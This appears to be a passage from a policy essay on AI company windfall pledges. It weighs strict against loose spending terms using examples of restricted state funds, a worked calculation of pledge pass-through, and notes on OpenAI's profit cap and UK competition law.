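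Legislatures can still ask voters to repeal a protected fund. Louisiana's legislature put an amendment on the April 2026 ballot to repeal certain education funds and dedicate the revenue to teachers' retirement, according to Ballotpedia's *Restricted use funds ballot measures*. A restriction can also include an exception. In Maryland, Lessner reported on a proposed amendment that would have let the governor tap special funds only after declaring an emergency and winning approval from three-fifths of the legislature. The governor could still have taken money from the funds in a real crisis, but not quietly in an ordinary budget.

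Strict limits on spending sometimes make it easier to raise money. Louisiana legislators considered a fuel tax increase that would take effect only if voters first approved tighter limits on how the money could be used, and Transport Topics' *Louisiana Voters OK Measure to Tighten Transportation Spending* suggested that the limits could help future increases pass. Taxpayers may accept a tax more readily when they trust that the money will be spent as promised. But strict terms can discourage a company from making a voluntary pledge, because each extra term makes the pledge more expensive to keep.

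A loose pledge can do more good than a strict one if strict terms would shrink the pledge enough. Suppose the loose pledge has a pass-through of 0.5 and the strict one 0.9. A loose pledge of $10 billion then adds $5 billion, and a strict pledge would need to be about $5.6 billion to add as much. The loose pledge is therefore better if strict terms would cut the company's offer by more than about 44 percent. It is also better on average if strict terms wouldn't reduce the amount but the company has less than about a 56 percent chance of accepting them.

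Nobody has measured how much strict terms deter AI companies from making pledges. OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' returns when it needed more capital, which suggests that strict terms do deter companies and that a company may abandon a costly term after accepting it. Companies might be more willing to accept strict terms if their competitors did too, but *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that UK authorities could treat industry-wide adoption of a Windfall Clause as a restriction on competition and declare the clause void. The post calls this unlikely and advises companies not to promote the clause loudly to each other.

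The case for flexibility is much stronger for the purpose of a pledge than for its amount. A company that promises to keep its other giving at a published share of profit can still change which causes it supports, but one that reserves $10 billion for retraining can't redirect the money if displaced workers turn out to need cash or health care instead. A company could fix the amount and the baseline in advance and let an independent body revise the purpose, although the original beneficiaries might then lose out to others.
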